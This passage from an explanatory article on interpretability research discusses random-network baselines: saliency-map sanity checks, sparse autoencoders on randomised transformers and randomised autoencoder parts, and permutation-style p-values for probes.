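where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, which the test treats as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this probably helps the gradient method to pass.

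Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that leaves the network intact. They blurred the parts of a photograph that a map marked as most important and measured how much the prediction worsened. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. A partly blurred photograph is unlike the training images, which is a weakness of this test, but blurring does test the trained network that the map is supposed to explain. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass.

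*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test with two new versions. The Smooth version uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The Efficient version randomises the whole network at once, which avoids having to choose which layers to randomise first. It then measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of how similar it is to the original. The random dots no longer pass, because they are equally complex for the trained and randomised networks. *Sanity Checks Revisited*, the 2023 workshop version of the paper, reports that both changes make the results more reliable.

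Even a repaired test can only rule methods out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing it the bare minimum for an explanation method. Some researchers still draw stronger conclusions when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier whose saliency maps changed a lot after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model actually uses. The maps may well be accurate, but the change isn't evidence of that, because maps of random dots would have changed just as much.

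### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same kind of test has caused a similar debate about language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ are the same for every input, while most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero at any one token. Researchers call each direction and its strength a feature, and hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the feature. The more accurate these judgements are, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

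Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on norm-matched random versions of each model, and on checkpoint 0. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. The norm-matched versions were closer than checkpoint 0 to the trained model in how well the autoencoder reproduced their activations, so the size of the random weights matters here too.

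The usual reply is that most features of random networks are tied to single tokens, and these are the easiest features to describe. One feature from checkpoint 0 was active on the word "papers" whether the passage was about sandpaper, essays or a vehicle's documents. A random transformer can produce such features because a token has the same embedding every time it occurs, and random layers preserve much of this information. In the control, a token's embedding is different each time, so no feature can consistently respond to a particular token, which explains the low scores.

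Heap and colleagues' own data support the reply. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens in a way that one description could capture.

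The experiment is therefore evidence against using the average score to measure what training produced. It does not show that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one, and Heap and colleagues do not claim this. Another of their results is also evidence against the score. They trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1B that used only four features at a time. Its interpretability scores were similar to those of the standard autoencoder, even though it reproduced the activations clearly worse.

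The result may also depend on the data and the size of the model. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. They also cite earlier work by Anthropic, in which interpretability scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

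### Random values inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model's trained weights and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the strengths $z_j$, and its decoder contains the directions $d_j$. In different versions, they froze the encoder at random values, froze the directions at random values, or trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

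The third version's average interpretability score was 0.88, close to the fully trained autoencoder's 0.90. It did at least as well on causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. In another type of autoencoder, the third version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained one.

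The autoencoder can still learn a great deal while its directions stay "near" their random start in this sense. If $r$ is the starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the autoencoder can learn $0.8r + 0.6t$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $t$. The activations in this experiment had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

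The completely frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and most of their results were clearly worse. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. With frozen directions, the causal-editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. But when Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to predict a concept such as sentiment, accuracy in one setting was 0.70 with either trained or frozen directions. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

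Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 chosen directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of which were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when it scores far better than a random baseline.

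### Which random network to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

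The paper compares a trained network's score with the scores of many randomised copies, which serve as controls, and calculates a p-value in the same way as Huang did for attention heads. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. In one example, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each film review and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. A random BERT still gives different words different vectors, so the average contains information about which words occur, and a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review.

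When probed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers still contain this information, much of which is already available from the token embeddings. If a probe doesn't beat the random baseline, its accuracy isn't evidence of learned processing, though such processing may still exist.

The choice of baseline determines what a researcher can conclude:

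- Randomising everything tests whether the result requires any training.
- Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings tests whether it requires more than the embeddings.
- Randomising a single block tests whether it requires what that block learned.
- Using a checkpoint from partway through training tests whether it requires the rest of the training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all do so. In the earlier example, each of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation naming either head alone would beat a random network but leave out half of the mechanism.
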